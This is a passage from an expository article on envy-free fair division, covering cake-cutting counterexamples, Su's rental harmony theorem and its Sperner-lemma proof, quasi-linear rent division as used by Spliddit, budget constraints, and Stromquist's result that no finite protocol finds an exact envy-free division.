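$$1 - 6 - 15 + 20 = 0.$$

Avvakumov and Karasev turn this sum into a counterexample. They start from the map that leaves every point in place, choose a division with five non-empty pieces, and pull the images of its six boundary points through the centre, which changes the degree by 6. They do the same with a division into four non-empty pieces, which has 15 boundary points, and with one into three, which has 20. Reflecting the map near the chosen points before pulling their images through reverses the sign of the change, so they can add or subtract 6, 15 or 20 as needed. The reflected map stays consistent because the pieces keep their order along the cake, so Avvakumov and Karasev can choose matching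 directions at all the points.

The resulting map has degree zero on the boundary. Its image there can shrink to a point without touching the centre, so the map extends to the inside of the simplex without reaching the centre. Consistency imposes no conditions on the inside, where no piece is empty. All six agents are then given the same preferences. At cuts x, they like the piece or pieces with the largest coordinate in the map's value at x. Six identical agents can divide the cake without envy only if all six pieces tie, which would require the map's value to be the centre, so no envy-free division exists.

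The agents in this counterexample judge a piece partly by where the other cuts are. Their preferences can't come from a continuous valuation of intervals in which values may be positive or negative and an empty interval is worth zero. Avvakumov and Karasev (2020) proved in *Equipartition of a segment* that for any such valuation and any n, some n−1 cuts make all the pieces equally valuable, which satisfies n agents who share that valuation.

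Their proof handles one prime factor at a time. To get six equal pieces, it first considers how each interval can be split into two parts of equal value, then finds three intervals whose halves all have the same value. This requires all agents to agree on which pieces are equal. When agents have different valuations of this kind, each assigning a number to every interval, the paper leaves existence open if n is not a prime power. The failure at six is therefore proved only for agents with arbitrary consistent preferences.

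When agents share pieces in groups, a contiguous envy-free division can fail to exist even if every agent has an additive valuation. *Cutting a Cake Fairly for Groups Revisited* (2023) shows this for two groups, one of which has a single member. For any total of n ≥ 4 agents, there are additive valuations of a partly good and partly bad cake for which every envy-free assignment needs at least n−3 cuts. With five agents, that means at least two cuts, but giving each group one contiguous piece allows only one.

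### Throwing pieces away

All these failures depend on the rule that every piece must go to an agent. If the referee may discard pieces that nobody wants, an envy-free division exists for any number of agents. Meunier and Zerbib left the proof as an exercise, and Avvakumov and Karasev supplied it.

The argument makes the agents behave as if they were hungry. For a small length ε, an agent whose favourite pieces are all shorter than ε names the longest piece instead. No agent then names an empty piece, so the existence proof for hungry agents applies and gives cuts at which different agents name different pieces. The last step is to take a limit of these cuts as ε shrinks to zero.

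If an agent kept naming a real favourite, closedness makes that piece a favourite at the limit, and the agent takes it. If it kept naming the longest piece as a substitute, its real favourites were shrinking to nothing, so at the limit it is happy with an empty piece. The referee gives it nothing and discards the piece it had named. Any number of agents can receive nothing, so the count no longer matters. This argument needs only the modest remedy that all empty pieces left by the same cuts are alike.

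For the three agents who always want the first piece, one such outcome is to make both cuts at the left end, give everyone nothing and discard the whole cake. This does not work for all preferences, though. Each agent must still get one of its favourites among all the pieces, including the discarded ones, so hungry agents would never accept getting nothing.

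## Su's rental harmony theorem

Su's 1999 paper, which published Simmons's cake argument, takes its title from a different problem. Su's friend Brad Mann was moving into a house with several housemates, and they could not agree on who should get which room or how much each should pay. The problem is whether the rent can always be split so that each person prefers a different room. Su found that Simmons's method, with one change, also answers this question.

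Room prices, like the lengths of cake pieces, are non-negative numbers with a fixed sum. But tenants want to pay as little as possible, and each share of the rent is tied to an indivisible room.

### Three conditions

The theorem concerns n tenants, n rooms and a fixed total rent. Given any list of prices that adds up to the rent, a tenant names one or more favourite rooms. Su assumes that:

1. each tenant finds some room acceptable at any prices;
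2. tenants are miserly, meaning that they always prefer a free room to one that costs money;
3. preferences are closed in the same sense as for cake, with prices in place of cuts.

Under these conditions, some list of prices gives rental harmony: each tenant can have a different room that is among that tenant's favourites.

The first condition excludes tenants who would reject every room, such as one who can pay at most $450 when all three rooms cost $500 each. The third excludes sharp cut-offs, such as when a tenant would choose the large room at any price below $500 but not at exactly $500.

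Miserliness excludes much more, including a closet that nobody would live in even for free and a tenant who would pay $10 for a slightly larger room when a smaller one is free. Frick, Houston-Edwards and Meunier (2017) point out in *Achieving Rental Harmony with a Secretive Roommate* that miserliness and closedness together also make tenants indifferent among free rooms. Suppose that rooms 1 and 2 are free and room 3 costs the whole rent. If room 2 cost one cent, room 1 would be the only free room and every tenant would choose it. By closedness, room 1 remains among every tenant's favourites as the price of room 2 falls to zero. Swapping the rooms gives the same result for room 2.

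A tenant's choice of room may depend on the prices of all the rooms. Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Quasilinear Rental Harmony*, gives the example of a tenant who takes the first room when four rooms cost 100, 200, 300 and 400, but the second when the last two prices are swapped. Azrieli and Shmaya (2014), in *Rental Harmony with Roommates*, explain why such a choice can be sensible. Someone choosing among three cars may buy the mid-range one and keep it for years if the best one is very expensive. If only the price of the best car falls, the same person may buy the cheapest car now and upgrade later.

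### Labels on the price triangle

With three rooms, the possible prices form a triangle. At each corner one room costs the whole rent, and along each side one room is free. Su divides the triangle into small cells and assigns each grid point an owner, as for cake, then asks each owner which room they would choose at that point's prices. The first condition guarantees that each owner will find a room acceptable.

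The labels on the boundary are the reverse of Sperner's. A hungry cake-eater never chooses piece 1 on the side where it is empty, but a miserly tenant always chooses room 1 on the side where it alone is free, so every label there is 1. At the corner where room 1 costs the whole rent, the label is 2 or 3.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rent a house for $1,500. Each has a fair price in mind for every room and chooses the room whose actual price is the smallest fraction of its fair price. This fraction is zero for a free room, so all three are miserly.

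| Fair price according to | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $900 | $300 | $300 |
| Ben | $600 | $300 | $600 |
| Cleo | $600 | $600 | $300 |

With prices in steps of $300, there are 21 grid points. In the picture, each point is labelled with its owner's initial and answer. The whole rent is on room 1 at the top corner, on room 2 at the bottom left and on room 3 at the bottom right.

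```
                     B3
                  A3    C2
               C3    B3    A2
            B3    A1    C2    B2
         A3    C1    B1    A1    C2
      C3    B1    A1    C1    B1    A1
```

As before, an edge between a 1 and a 2 is a door. The side with 1s and the side with 2s meet only at the bottom right corner, where the label switches once, so there is exactly one outside door. A walk that enters there has no other outside door to leave by, so it must end in a cell with all three labels. Procaccia, Zhao and de Raaij (2026) prove the three-tenant case this way in *Rent division*.

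Miserliness settles the answers on the boundary in advance, apart from ties at the corners. The walk therefore needs only five proposals:

| Price of room 1 | Price of room 2 | Price of room 3 | Tenant asked | Room chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 | $900 | Ana | 1 |
| $600 | $300 | $600 | Cleo | 2 |
| $300 | $600 | $600 | Ben | 1 |
| $600 | $600 | $300 | Ana | 1 |
| $900 | $300 | $300 | Ben | 3 |

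The walk stops once Ben chooses room 3, in a cell where Ana has chosen room 1 and Cleo room 2. The prices at the centre of that cell, $700, $400 and $400, are exactly envy-free. Ana pays seven ninths of her fair price for room 1, while either of the other rooms would cost her a third more than she thinks fair. Ben and Cleo each pay two thirds of their fair price and would do worse in any other room.

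A grid this coarse will not usually give an exact answer. PBS Infinite Series' *Splitting Rent with Triangles* uses steps of a thousandth of the rent, and its three tenants end up paying 160, 462 and 377 thousandths, which leaves one thousandth unpaid. Refining the grid further and taking a limit gives exact rental harmony, by the same argument as for cake.

Stopping early does less harm here than in cake-cutting, where a very thin strip may hold much of an agent's value. The error in a rent division is an amount of money, and Su suggests stopping when it falls below the smallest amount the housemates care about, perhaps a penny. The *New York Times* writer Albert Sun and two roommates used Su's paper to divide the rent on their Manhattan apartment, according to MAA's *An Envy Free Solution to the Rent Division Problem* (2014).

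### The dual triangle

For any number of rooms, the proof needs a version of Sperner's lemma for the reversed labels. Herbert Scarf had proved such a version, in which some cell has all the labels if every boundary point is labeled with the number of a coordinate that equals zero there. Su derives it from Sperner's lemma by replacing the simplex of prices with its dual.

With three rooms, the midpoints of the price triangle's sides split its boundary into three pieces, each of which bends around a corner. Straightening each piece turns the outline into a new triangle, with the old midpoints as its corners and the old corners in the middle of its sides. The cells inside deform with the outline, but none tears or merges with another.

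At the old midpoint where room 1 is free, the label is 1. The opposite side of the new triangle is the stretch around the corner where room 1 costs the whole rent. Everywhere on that stretch, some room is free and room 1 costs at least as much as any other, so nobody names room 1. The same holds for rooms 2 and 3, so the new triangle has a different label at each corner, and each side lacks the label of the opposite corner. This is a Sperner labelling, so some cell has all three labels, as does the matching cell in the price triangle.

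With four rooms, the possible prices form a tetrahedron, with one room free on each face, two along each edge and three at each corner. Taking the dual turns each face into a corner and each corner into a face, and the labels again follow Sperner's pattern.

### Weaker conditions and negative rents

The dual argument requires only a weaker condition than miserliness, which Su calls condition (2'): nobody chooses the most expensive room when some room is free. Under this condition, a tenant may prefer paying a little for a better room to taking a free one. If one of n rooms is free, the other n−1 share the rent, so the most expensive costs at least 1/(n−1) of the total. Condition (2') therefore holds if a tenant always prefers a free room to any room at that price or above, which is $750 for three rooms and a total rent of $1,500.

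Condition (2') can still fail if the rent is low or one room is much better than the others. Segal-Halevi describes a house with a spacious living room, two basements and a total rent of 1,000. A quasi-linear tenant, who compares rooms by value minus price, values the living room at 800 and each basement at 100. If the living room costs 600 and the basements cost 400 and 0, this tenant chooses the living room even though it is the most expensive room and a basement is free.

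Su thought that the condition could probably be weakened further, but left open how much it can be weakened while rents stay non-negative. It cannot be dropped entirely. Suppose two tenants rent a house for $100, and each would pay up to $300 more for the large room than for the small one. Even if the large room costs $100 and the small one is free, both want the large room.

If negative rents are allowed, the large room can cost $200 and the tenant in the small room can receive $100. In Su's general method, every tenant pays a fixed sum K into a pool, which covers the rent. The money left over becomes rebates attached to the rooms, and a rebate may exceed K. In this example, K could be $250, so the pool would hold $500 and $400 would be left after rent. Rebates of $50 for the large room and $350 for the small one then give the prices above. Tenants want rebates, so the problem is now like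 dividing a cake. In place of miserliness, the method requires that nobody chooses a room with no rebate, which is reasonable if K is large.

Segal-Halevi makes this precise. Suppose that there is a sum M such that, whenever the most expensive room costs at least M more than the cheapest, every tenant has a favourite that is not among the most expensive. Each point x of the simplex can then represent the prices

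$$p_j = \frac{R}{n} + (n-1)M\left(\frac{1}{n} - x_j\right),$$

where R is the total rent. These prices always sum to R, and a larger coordinate means a lower price. If $x_j = 0$, room j is as expensive as any room can be, and some other room is cheaper by at least M, so the owner can name a room whose coordinate is positive. The labels follow Sperner's pattern directly, without the dual. The same proof works for miserly tenants, who never end up with negative rents, because a miser who pays for a room would envy a housemate who receives money.

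Su doubted that subsidies would last in practice. The paying housemates could get rid of the subsidised one, keep the money and use the spare room.

### Chores

Su's theorem also covers the division of a chore that lies on a line, such as a night's watch that several guards must split into unbroken shifts, if we treat the rent as the chore and ignore the rooms. The price of a room becomes the length of a shift, and a free room becomes an empty shift. The conditions become that the guards must cover the whole night, that each prefers an empty shift to a non-empty one, and that preferences are closed. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, observe that the rent and chore problems are identical if an agent's valuation of a piece may depend on its position and on the whole division.

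Sun and Li credit Elisha Peterson and Su with exact envy-free protocols for dividing chores among four agents in 2002 and among any number in 2009. These protocols cut the chore into many parts and reassemble them, whereas the rent argument gives each agent one contiguous share.

Reversing the signs of the valuations is not enough to turn a cake division into a chore division. An agent that values three pieces at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 wants the first piece if the numbers measure pleasure and the third if they measure tedium. An envy-free cake division gives every agent a piece it values most, while an envy-free chore division gives every agent a piece it minds least. Two agents can convert one into the other by swapping pieces. With more agents, as Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note, finding the right change would amount to rebuilding Su's dual labelling.

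Hunger and miserliness serve the same purpose in the two proofs, which is to restrict the labels on the boundary. When one or more coordinates are zero, a hungry agent names a nonzero coordinate and a miserly agent names a zero one. Without such a restriction, every agent could name piece 1 at every point, and no cell would have all the labels.

Which condition applies depends on whether the thing being divided is good or bad. Azrieli and Shmaya consider an academic department that must assign fixed administrative tasks and divide a sum of money as compensation. Although the tasks are burdens, the money being divided is a good. Nobody is likely to want an unpaid task, so the agents behave like hungry cake-eaters.

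Azrieli and Shmaya also derive the cake theorem from the rent theorem. For three agents, they join the midpoints of the sides of the price triangle to make a smaller, upside-down triangle. Inside it, the agents choose rooms as they would choose pieces of cake, with each corner of the small triangle representing a division in which one piece is the whole cake. Outside it, the agents like every room that costs at most a third of the rent. On its border, they like every room that either rule allows.

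These invented tenants have closed preferences and always like free rooms, so the rent theorem gives prices at which each can have a favourite. The prices can't lie outside the small triangle, because some room there costs more than a third of the rent and nobody likes it. They can't lie on its border either, where one piece of cake is empty and the matching room costs half the rent. So the prices lie inside the triangle and represent an envy-free division of the cake.

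### A housemate with unknown preferences

Rental harmony is possible even if one tenant doesn't reveal their preferences in advance. With two tenants, this is cut and choose. One tenant sets prices at which they would be equally happy with either room, and the other picks a room. Frick and colleagues give an algorithm for any number of tenants, with an error of about a cent.

For three tenants, the referee asks Larry and Moe, but not Curly, to each name a favourite room at every grid point, then combines each pair of answers into one label. In the PBS version of the rule, the label is 1 if the answers are 1 and 1 or 1 and 2, in either order. It is 2 for 2 and 2 or 2 and 3, and 3 for 3 and 3 or 3 and 1.

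On a side where one room is free, both tenants name that room, so the label is its number. At a corner two rooms are free, and the referee asks Larry and Moe to name different ones. The corners then have the labels 1, 2 and 3, and the label along each side matches the label at one of its ends. This is an ordinary Sperner labelling, so some small cell has all three labels.

At the corners of this cell, Larry and Moe between them have named every room, because a corner gets the label 1 only if one of them named room 1, and likewise for the other labels. Each has also named at least two rooms. If Larry had named only room 1, for example, no pair could have produced the label 2. So whichever room Curly takes, Larry and Moe each have a favourite among the other two, and each of those rooms is a favourite of at least one of them. They can therefore take one each without envy. For more tenants,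 Frick and colleagues average the answers of the n−1 known tenants and use Hall's theorem, much as in the proof of Woodall's theorem for cake.

This result does not require miserly tenants. *Fair Division with a Secretive Agent* (2018) proves it for tenants whose satisfaction with a room is bounded, varies continuously with its price and falls as the price rises, although rents may then be negative.

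According to Segal-Halevi, Frédéric Meunier and Su proved in 2019 that n+1 people can set prices for n rooms so that, whoever drops out, the others can share the rooms without envy. McGinnis and Zerbib report a theorem about people who each need a room in each of two buildings, such as a bedroom and an office. If each building has n rooms and 2n−1 people apply, there are prices at which some n of them can each have their preferred pair.

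### Several tenants to a room

Azrieli and Shmaya extend the theorem to houses with shared rooms. Suppose four tenants rent a house with one double room and two singles. If the double costs $800, each of its occupants pays $400. We cannot simply treat the double as two rooms and apply Su's theorem, because a tenant's choice may depend on all the prices, and the tenants' choices among the three rooms do not determine what they would choose if the two places in the double had different prices.

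The proof instead compares demand with the number of places. A set of rooms has enough demand if at least as many tenants like one or more of its rooms as there are places in the set. If the double lacks enough demand at some prices, at most one tenant likes it. The other three must like singles, so the two singles together have enough demand.

Lloyd Shapley's generalisation of the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz theorem uses this kind of balance to show that there are prices at which every set of non-free rooms has enough demand. Sets that include a free room also have enough demand, because every tenant likes free rooms. Hall's theorem then guarantees that every place can go to a tenant who likes the room.

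The tenants in Su's theorem care about rooms and prices but not about who their roommates are. In *Rent Division with Picky Roommates* (2024), each tenant also puts a value on every possible roommate. Its algorithms look for the assignment with the greatest total value and for prices that minimize envy, a weaker aim than eliminating it.

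## Rent division when tenants put a money value on each room

Su's tenants may react to prices in almost any way, as long as they take a free room when there is one. Economists usually assume a different kind of tenant, who gives each room a money value and picks the room with the largest surplus. If tenant i values room j at $v_{ij}$ and the room costs $p_j$, the surplus is

$$v_{ij} - p_j.$$

Economists call tenants who put a money value on each room quasi-linear. An extra dollar of rent reduces their surplus by one dollar, whichever room they have and however much they already pay. David Gale proved in 1960 that quasi-linear tenants can always divide the rent without envy, although some rooms may need a negative price.

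### Two families of tenants

The tenant in the last section chose a living room worth 800, at a price of 600, over a free basement worth 100. This tenant has quasi-linear preferences, and the choice violates both miserliness and Su's weaker condition (2').

With three or more rooms, a quasi-linear tenant is miserly only if they value all the rooms equally. Someone who values one room at $50 more than another would rather pay $20 for the better room than have the worse one for free.

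Miserly tenants are also usually not quasi-linear. A quasi-linear tenant's choice between two rooms depends only on the difference between their prices. Swapping the prices of two other rooms therefore can't change that choice, though it can change a miserly tenant's. Ana, who compared each price with a fair price, isn't quasi-linear either. She is indifferent between rooms 1 and 2 when they cost $300 and $100, and also when they cost $600 and $200, although the price difference has doubled.

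The condition behind the price formula in the last section covers both families. Segal-Halevi calls tenants who meet it "convincible", meaning that none of them would choose the most expensive room if the price gap were M.

For quasi-linear tenants, M can be the largest difference between any tenant's values for two rooms. That difference is 700 for the living-room tenant, and with a rent of 1,000 the formula becomes $p_j = 800 - 1400x_j$. On the side of the triangle where $x_1 = 0$, the living room costs 800 and the two basements together cost 200, so at least one basement costs 100 or less. Because that basement costs at least 700 less than the living room, the tenant likes it at least as much. The tenant can therefore choose a room with a positive coordinate, as Sperner's lemma requires.

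For miserly tenants, M can equal the rent R, which gives $p_j = R - (n-1)Rx_j$. If $x_j = 0$, room j costs the whole rent. Some other room then has a coordinate of at least 1/(n−1) and so costs nothing or less, and a miserly tenant takes such a room.

One proof therefore covers both families, and Segal-Halevi notes that the results on shared rooms and secretive tenants also hold for quasi-linear tenants. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because if every tenant preferred room 1 at any price to room 2 at any price, whoever got room 2 would envy the tenant in room 1.

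### Rooms first, then prices

Sperner's lemma still gives only a sequence of approximations. For quasi-linear tenants there is an exact method, because n numbers, one value for each room, describe a tenant's preferences completely. A referee who has everyone's values can assign the rooms and set the prices separately.

Suppose that some prices are envy-free when each tenant i has room π(i), and let σ be any other assignment of the rooms. Since nobody envies anyone,

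$$v_{i\pi(i)} - p_{\pi(i)} \ge v_{i\sigma(i)} - p_{\sigma(i)} \quad \text{for every tenant } i.$$

Adding these inequalities over all tenants cancels the prices, because both assignments use every room once and so the prices on each side sum to the rent. The total value of π is therefore at least that of σ, so an envy-free division must use an assignment with the greatest possible total value.

If σ has the same total value as π, the two sides of the sum are equal, so every inequality in it is an equality. Each tenant i is then equally happy with σ(i) and π(i), so the same prices are envy-free for σ. The referee can therefore pick any assignment with the greatest total value, and envy-free prices will exist for it.

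Finding such an assignment is a standard maximum-weight matching problem, which computers solve quickly without trying all n! assignments. The prices must then sum to the rent and satisfy one linear inequality for each tenant and each room assigned to someone else. Finding these prices is a linear programming problem, which computers also solve quickly. Gal, Mash and colleagues (2017), in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, built their algorithm on these two steps.

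The method also depends on the referee being able to ask for values. Suppose that two identical tenants share a house for $1,000, and each values the large room at d dollars more than the small one. The only envy-free price for the large room is

$$\frac{1000 + d}{2},$$

because both tenants want the large room at any lower price and the small room at any higher one. If the tenants state their values, the referee can calculate this price at once.

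If the referee can only propose prices and ask which room a tenant would choose, as in Su's procedure, each answer shows only that the price was not too high or not too low. Even a proposal at exactly the right price may go unnoticed, since both tenants might happen to name the same room. Twenty questions, each halving the range, narrow the price down to about a tenth of a cent. But infinitely many prices remain possible, and no finite number of questions is certain to single out the right one. (With cake, even questions about exact values are not enough, as Stromquist proved.)

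### A room with a negative price

In an example from lecture slides by Procaccia and colleagues, four tenants rent a house for $100, and none of them places any value on room 4.

| Value to | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 36 | 34 | 30 | 0 |
| Tenant 2 | 31 | 36 | 33 | 0 |
| Tenant 3 | 34 | 30 | 36 | 0 |
| Tenant 4 | 32 | 33 | 35 | 0 |

The best assignment gives each tenant the room with their own number, for a total value of 108. The next best total is 107, so tenant 4 must get room 4.

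Suppose room 4 has a price q of zero or more. Tenant 4's surplus is then −q, and to keep tenant 4 from envying the others, rooms 1, 2 and 3 must cost at least 32 + q, 33 + q and 35 + q. The four prices then total at least 100 + 4q. As the rent is only 100, q must be zero and the other prices must be exactly 32, 33 and 35. But at those prices tenant 3 has a surplus of 1 in room 3 and would have 2 in room 1. So envy-free prices cannot all be non-negative.

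If room 4 may have a negative price, the prices 32.75, 32.75, 34.75 and −0.25 work. They give these surpluses:

| Surplus to | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 3.25 | 1.25 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| Tenant 2 | −1.75 | 3.25 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| Tenant 3 | 1.25 | −2.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Tenant 4 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A quarter of a dollar is also the smallest payment to tenant 4 that prevents envy. If tenant 4 receives u dollars, rooms 2 and 3 must cost at least 33 − u and 35 − u, respectively. Tenant 3 will stay in room 3 only if room 1 is at most $2 cheaper, so room 1 must cost at least 33 − u. The four prices, counting tenant 4's as −u, then sum to at least 101 − 4u. They must sum to 100, so u must be at least 0.25.

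Housemates who refuse to pay anyone to live with them may have to accept some envy. The procedure in Brams and Kilgour's *Competitive Fair Division* (2001) never sets a negative price, but it can leave tenants envious. In *Competitive envy-free division*, Sung and Vlach (2004) look for an envy-free division and, if none exists, find a division in which every envious tenant lives rent-free. In the example, prices of 33, 33, 34 and 0 do this, and only tenant 4 is envious, by one dollar.

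### Two calculators

In 2014 the *New York Times* put Su's procedure online as a rent calculator (Procaccia 2014, *Spliddit in the New York Times*). According to UrbanTurf's *Is This the Fairest Way to Split the Rent?*, the calculator's makers warn that it won't work if someone wants none of the rooms, or if someone would always take the most expensive room even when another costs nothing. The first case violates Su's first condition, and the second violates condition (2').

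Spliddit, a free fair-division website, used the quasi-linear model. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024) reports that the site operated from 2014 to 2022 and solved more than 30,000 rent problems. Each tenant entered values for all the rooms once, and the values had to add up to the rent. Since the room prices also add up to the rent, a tenant's surpluses (value minus price) sum to zero over all the rooms, so the largest is never negative. An envy-free division gives each tenant a room with their largest surplus, so nobody pays more than their room is worth to them.

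The *Times* calculator suits a wider range of tastes, including Ana's, but it needs many answers from each person, and the housemates can't control which envy-free prices they get. Spliddit needed only one round of answers and could choose among all the envy-free prices.

Tenants can gain by misstating their values. Suppose the rent is $1,000, Dan values the large room at $800 and the small one at $200, and Eve values them at $600 and $400. If Dan takes the large room for $700 and Eve takes the small one for $300, each has a surplus (value minus rent) of $100. If Dan claims to value the rooms at $620 and $380, the large-room rent that equalises the stated surpluses is $610, and Dan's true surplus rises to $190. No method that always gives an envy-free division can prevent this entirely, because envy-free divisions are efficient and Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1979 that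 no efficient method is immune to misreporting. Procaccia and colleagues consider misreporting largely a non-issue for rent division in practice.

### Choosing among envy-free prices

There are usually many envy-free prices, and some look unfair. In an example from Gal and colleagues, three tenants rent an apartment for $3, and each values a different room at $3 and the other rooms at nothing. Charging tenant 1 the whole rent is envy-free, because tenant 1 would then have a surplus of zero in every room. All envy-free divisions have the same total surplus, which is the greatest total value minus the rent, so maximising it doesn't help to choose among them.

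From April 2015, Spliddit chose the maximin solution, the envy-free prices that make the smallest surplus as large as possible. This adds one variable to the linear program, a lower bound t on every tenant's surplus, and the program maximises t. In the $3 apartment, each tenant then pays $1.

In the four-room house, the total surplus is 108 − 100 = 8, so the smallest of the four surpluses can't exceed 2. Prices of 34, 34, 34 and −2 are envy-free and give every tenant a surplus of exactly 2, so they are the maximin solution. Tenant 4 is therefore paid eight times as much as is needed to avoid envy. Spliddit's algorithm tried non-negative prices first and allowed negative ones only when they were necessary, as they would be in this house.

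It isn't always possible to give everyone the same surplus. These are the values that one real household entered on Spliddit, for a rent of $2,935:

| Value to | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | $2,227 | $708 | $0 |
| Tenant 2 | $258 | $1,378 | $1,299 |
| Tenant 3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $935 |

Each tenant gets the room with their own number. The maximin prices are about $1,813, $600 and $521, which leave tenants 1 and 3 with a surplus of $414 each and tenant 2 with $778. The price of room 2 can't be higher, because at these prices tenant 2 likes room 3 just as much. Raising the price of room 2 alone would make tenant 2 envy tenant 3, and raising the price of room 3 as well would reduce tenant 3's surplus, which is already tied for the smallest.

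Gal and colleagues show that in every maximin solution, a chain of ties leads from each better-off tenant to one of the worst off, with each tenant liking the next one's room as much as their own at the current prices. Otherwise, some rent could be shifted to the better-off without causing envy. The maximin solution therefore also minimises the gap between the largest and smallest surplus. Other envy-free prices can't raise the smallest surplus, so they could narrow the gap only by raising the best-off tenant's rent more than the worst-off tenant's. Someone in the chain between them would then face a larger increase than the next tenant, and would envy that tenant.

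The reverse is false. In the household above, prices of about $1,571, $722 and $643 give surpluses of $656, $656 and $292. The gap between the largest and smallest surpluses is still $364, but the worst-off tenant's surplus is $121 lower.

On over 1,300 real problems from 2015 with two to four tenants, the maximin solution narrowed the gap by an average of 9 percent of the rent compared with an arbitrary envy-free solution. Gal and colleagues also asked Spliddit users to compare two solutions to their own rent problem. The users rated the maximin solution as significantly fairer, both to themselves and to their housemates.

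Because of these ties, a tiny change in someone's preferences can create envy, as the web page for *Robust Rental Harmony*, another rent-splitting tool, points out. At the maximin prices in the four-room house, tenants 1, 2 and 3 are indifferent between their own room and room 4, so any of them who came to value room 4 at even one cent would envy tenant 4. *Robust Rental Harmony* instead looks for the room assignment and prices that are as far from envy as possible.

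### Budgets

The quasi-linear model puts no limit on what a tenant can pay, but real tenants often have one. In 2016, a Spliddit user complained of being assigned a room that was too expensive, which happened because the site didn't let tenants enter a maximum price. Procaccia, Velez and Yu (2018), in *Fair Rent Division on a Budget*, show that budget limits can make an envy-free division impossible. Suppose that two tenants rent a house for $1,000, both value the large room at $800 and the small one at $200, and neither can pay more than $600. The division is envy-free only if the large room costs $800, which neither tenant can pay.

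A strict budget violates Su's closedness condition. If the large room costs a cent more than $600, both tenants have to choose the small one. At exactly $600 they can afford the large room and prefer it, because its surplus is $200 and the small room's is −$200. Their choice switches from one room to the other without a price at which they like both.

Budgets also complicate the first step of the algorithm, because assignments with the same total value are no longer interchangeable. If two tenants both value one room at the full rent and the other at nothing, giving the good room to either tenant produces the same total value, but only a tenant with enough money can pay for it. Procaccia, Velez and Yu's algorithm therefore searches the assignments with the highest total value for one that leaves the most slack under the budgets, and then solves for the prices. It runs in polynomial time,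 meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If no envy-free division fits the budgets, a variant finds one that minimizes the largest overrun.

*Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) extends this to tenants who have a different limit for each room, and to rooms with a minimum or maximum rent. To raise a rent that is below its minimum, the algorithm lowers others by the same total amount. If a tenant whose rent is rising is indifferent between their room and another, the other room's rent must rise at least as fast, or the tenant would become envious. The algorithm stops when all rents are within their limits or when these ties block every further change. The second outcome proves that no envy-free division meets the limits. With a minimum rent of zero for every room, the algorithm would report that the four-room house has no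 solution.

Other researchers change what counts as a solution. In *Fair rent division on a budget revisited*, Airiau, Gilbert and colleagues propose ignoring a tenant's envy of any room that tenant can't afford. That doesn't help the two tenants with $600 each, since each can afford the other's room. But they could swap rooms halfway through the year and pay $500 each. Giving every tenant equal time in each room always works if each can afford an equal share of the rent.

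*A polynomial algorithm for maxmin and minmax envy-free rent division* (2020) studies soft budgets, which tenants can exceed, though each dollar over the limit counts for more than a dollar under it. If each dollar above $600 counts as much as three ordinary dollars for the two tenants, a price of $700 for the large room is envy-free, because both rooms give a surplus of −$100. Tenants with soft budgets are convincible, since a price difference always matters to them at least as much as it would without the budget, so an envy-free division always exists. *Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Fair Rent Division* (Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi, 2018) considers a broader class of tenants, whose satisfaction with a room falls continuously as its price rises, along a line that may bend at several points. It gives efficient algorithms that come as close to an envy-free division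 for these tenants as desired.

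## Why no finite protocol finds an exact division

No finite protocol can guarantee an envy-free division among three or more agents who each get one interval. Walter Stromquist submitted this result in October 2007. At a Dagstuhl seminar on fair division that June, Steven Brams had asked whether a finite protocol could divide a cake among three people with two cuts and leave nobody envious. The methods known at the time were not finite. Su's method only converges towards the right cuts, and moving-knife procedures have people watch several knives move continuously.

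Stromquist imagines an adversary who answers for all the agents and settles their valuations as late as possible. Whenever the protocol is about to find a correct cut, the adversary changes the valuations slightly, so that the correct cut is somewhere else but every earlier answer is still true.

### What counts as a finite protocol

At each step in Stromquist's version of the query model, the referee picks an agent and a number α, and the agent marks the point x on the cake for which [0,x] is worth exactly α to it. Every agent then reports its own value for [0,x]. The referee may use any calculation to choose the next question. To finish, the referee cuts at n−1 of the marks and hands out the pieces.

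These steps cover the cut and value queries described earlier. To find where an interval starting at a mark a reaches the value t, the referee adds t to the agent's value for [0,a] and asks for the point x where [0,x] has that total value. The proof also works if the referee may place marks directly at calculated points, so it covers value queries about arbitrary intervals too. *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves* (Hollender, Maystre and Risse, 2026) studies referees who can ask only for values and notes that the impossibility holds with or without cut queries.

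A finite protocol always stops, but it is bounded only if some fixed number of steps is always enough. The protocol that Brams and Alan Taylor published in 1995, which can give each agent several separate pieces, is finite but can take arbitrarily many steps. Stromquist's theorem rules out any finite protocol for contiguous pieces, whether bounded or not.

Tossing coins does not help a referee who needs a guarantee. Once we fix the results of all the tosses in advance, a random protocol becomes an ordinary one, and some set of valuations defeats it. (This leaves aside protocols that are merely very likely to succeed.)

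The definition must prevent agents from encoding their whole valuations in single marks. A continuous additive valuation is determined by its values on [0,x] for rational x, which form an infinite list of numbers. A single number can encode such a list. Two numbers can be combined by alternating their digits, so that 0.36 and 0.28 become 0.3268, and a similar scheme works for infinitely many. Each agent except the last could ignore the question and mark the cake at the number that encodes its valuation. The last agent could then decode the marks, work out an envy-free division privately and mark the cuts.

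This takes only finitely many marks, but Stromquist writes, "We turn away from it in horror." Requiring honest answers rules it out. An agent asked for its 1/2-point must then mark that point, so a finite protocol reveals only finitely many facts about the agent's valuation.

Stromquist took the trick from Woeginger and Sgall, who used a milder version in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, where each agent encodes only the points that divide the cake into n parts of equal value. They point out that a protocol must give a fair share even to an agent who answers the questions as asked, which meets the objection that agents might instead announce whatever number they like. They add that assuming honesty does not weaken an impossibility proof, since a protocol that fails with honest agents has already failed.

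### Three agents and one pair of cuts

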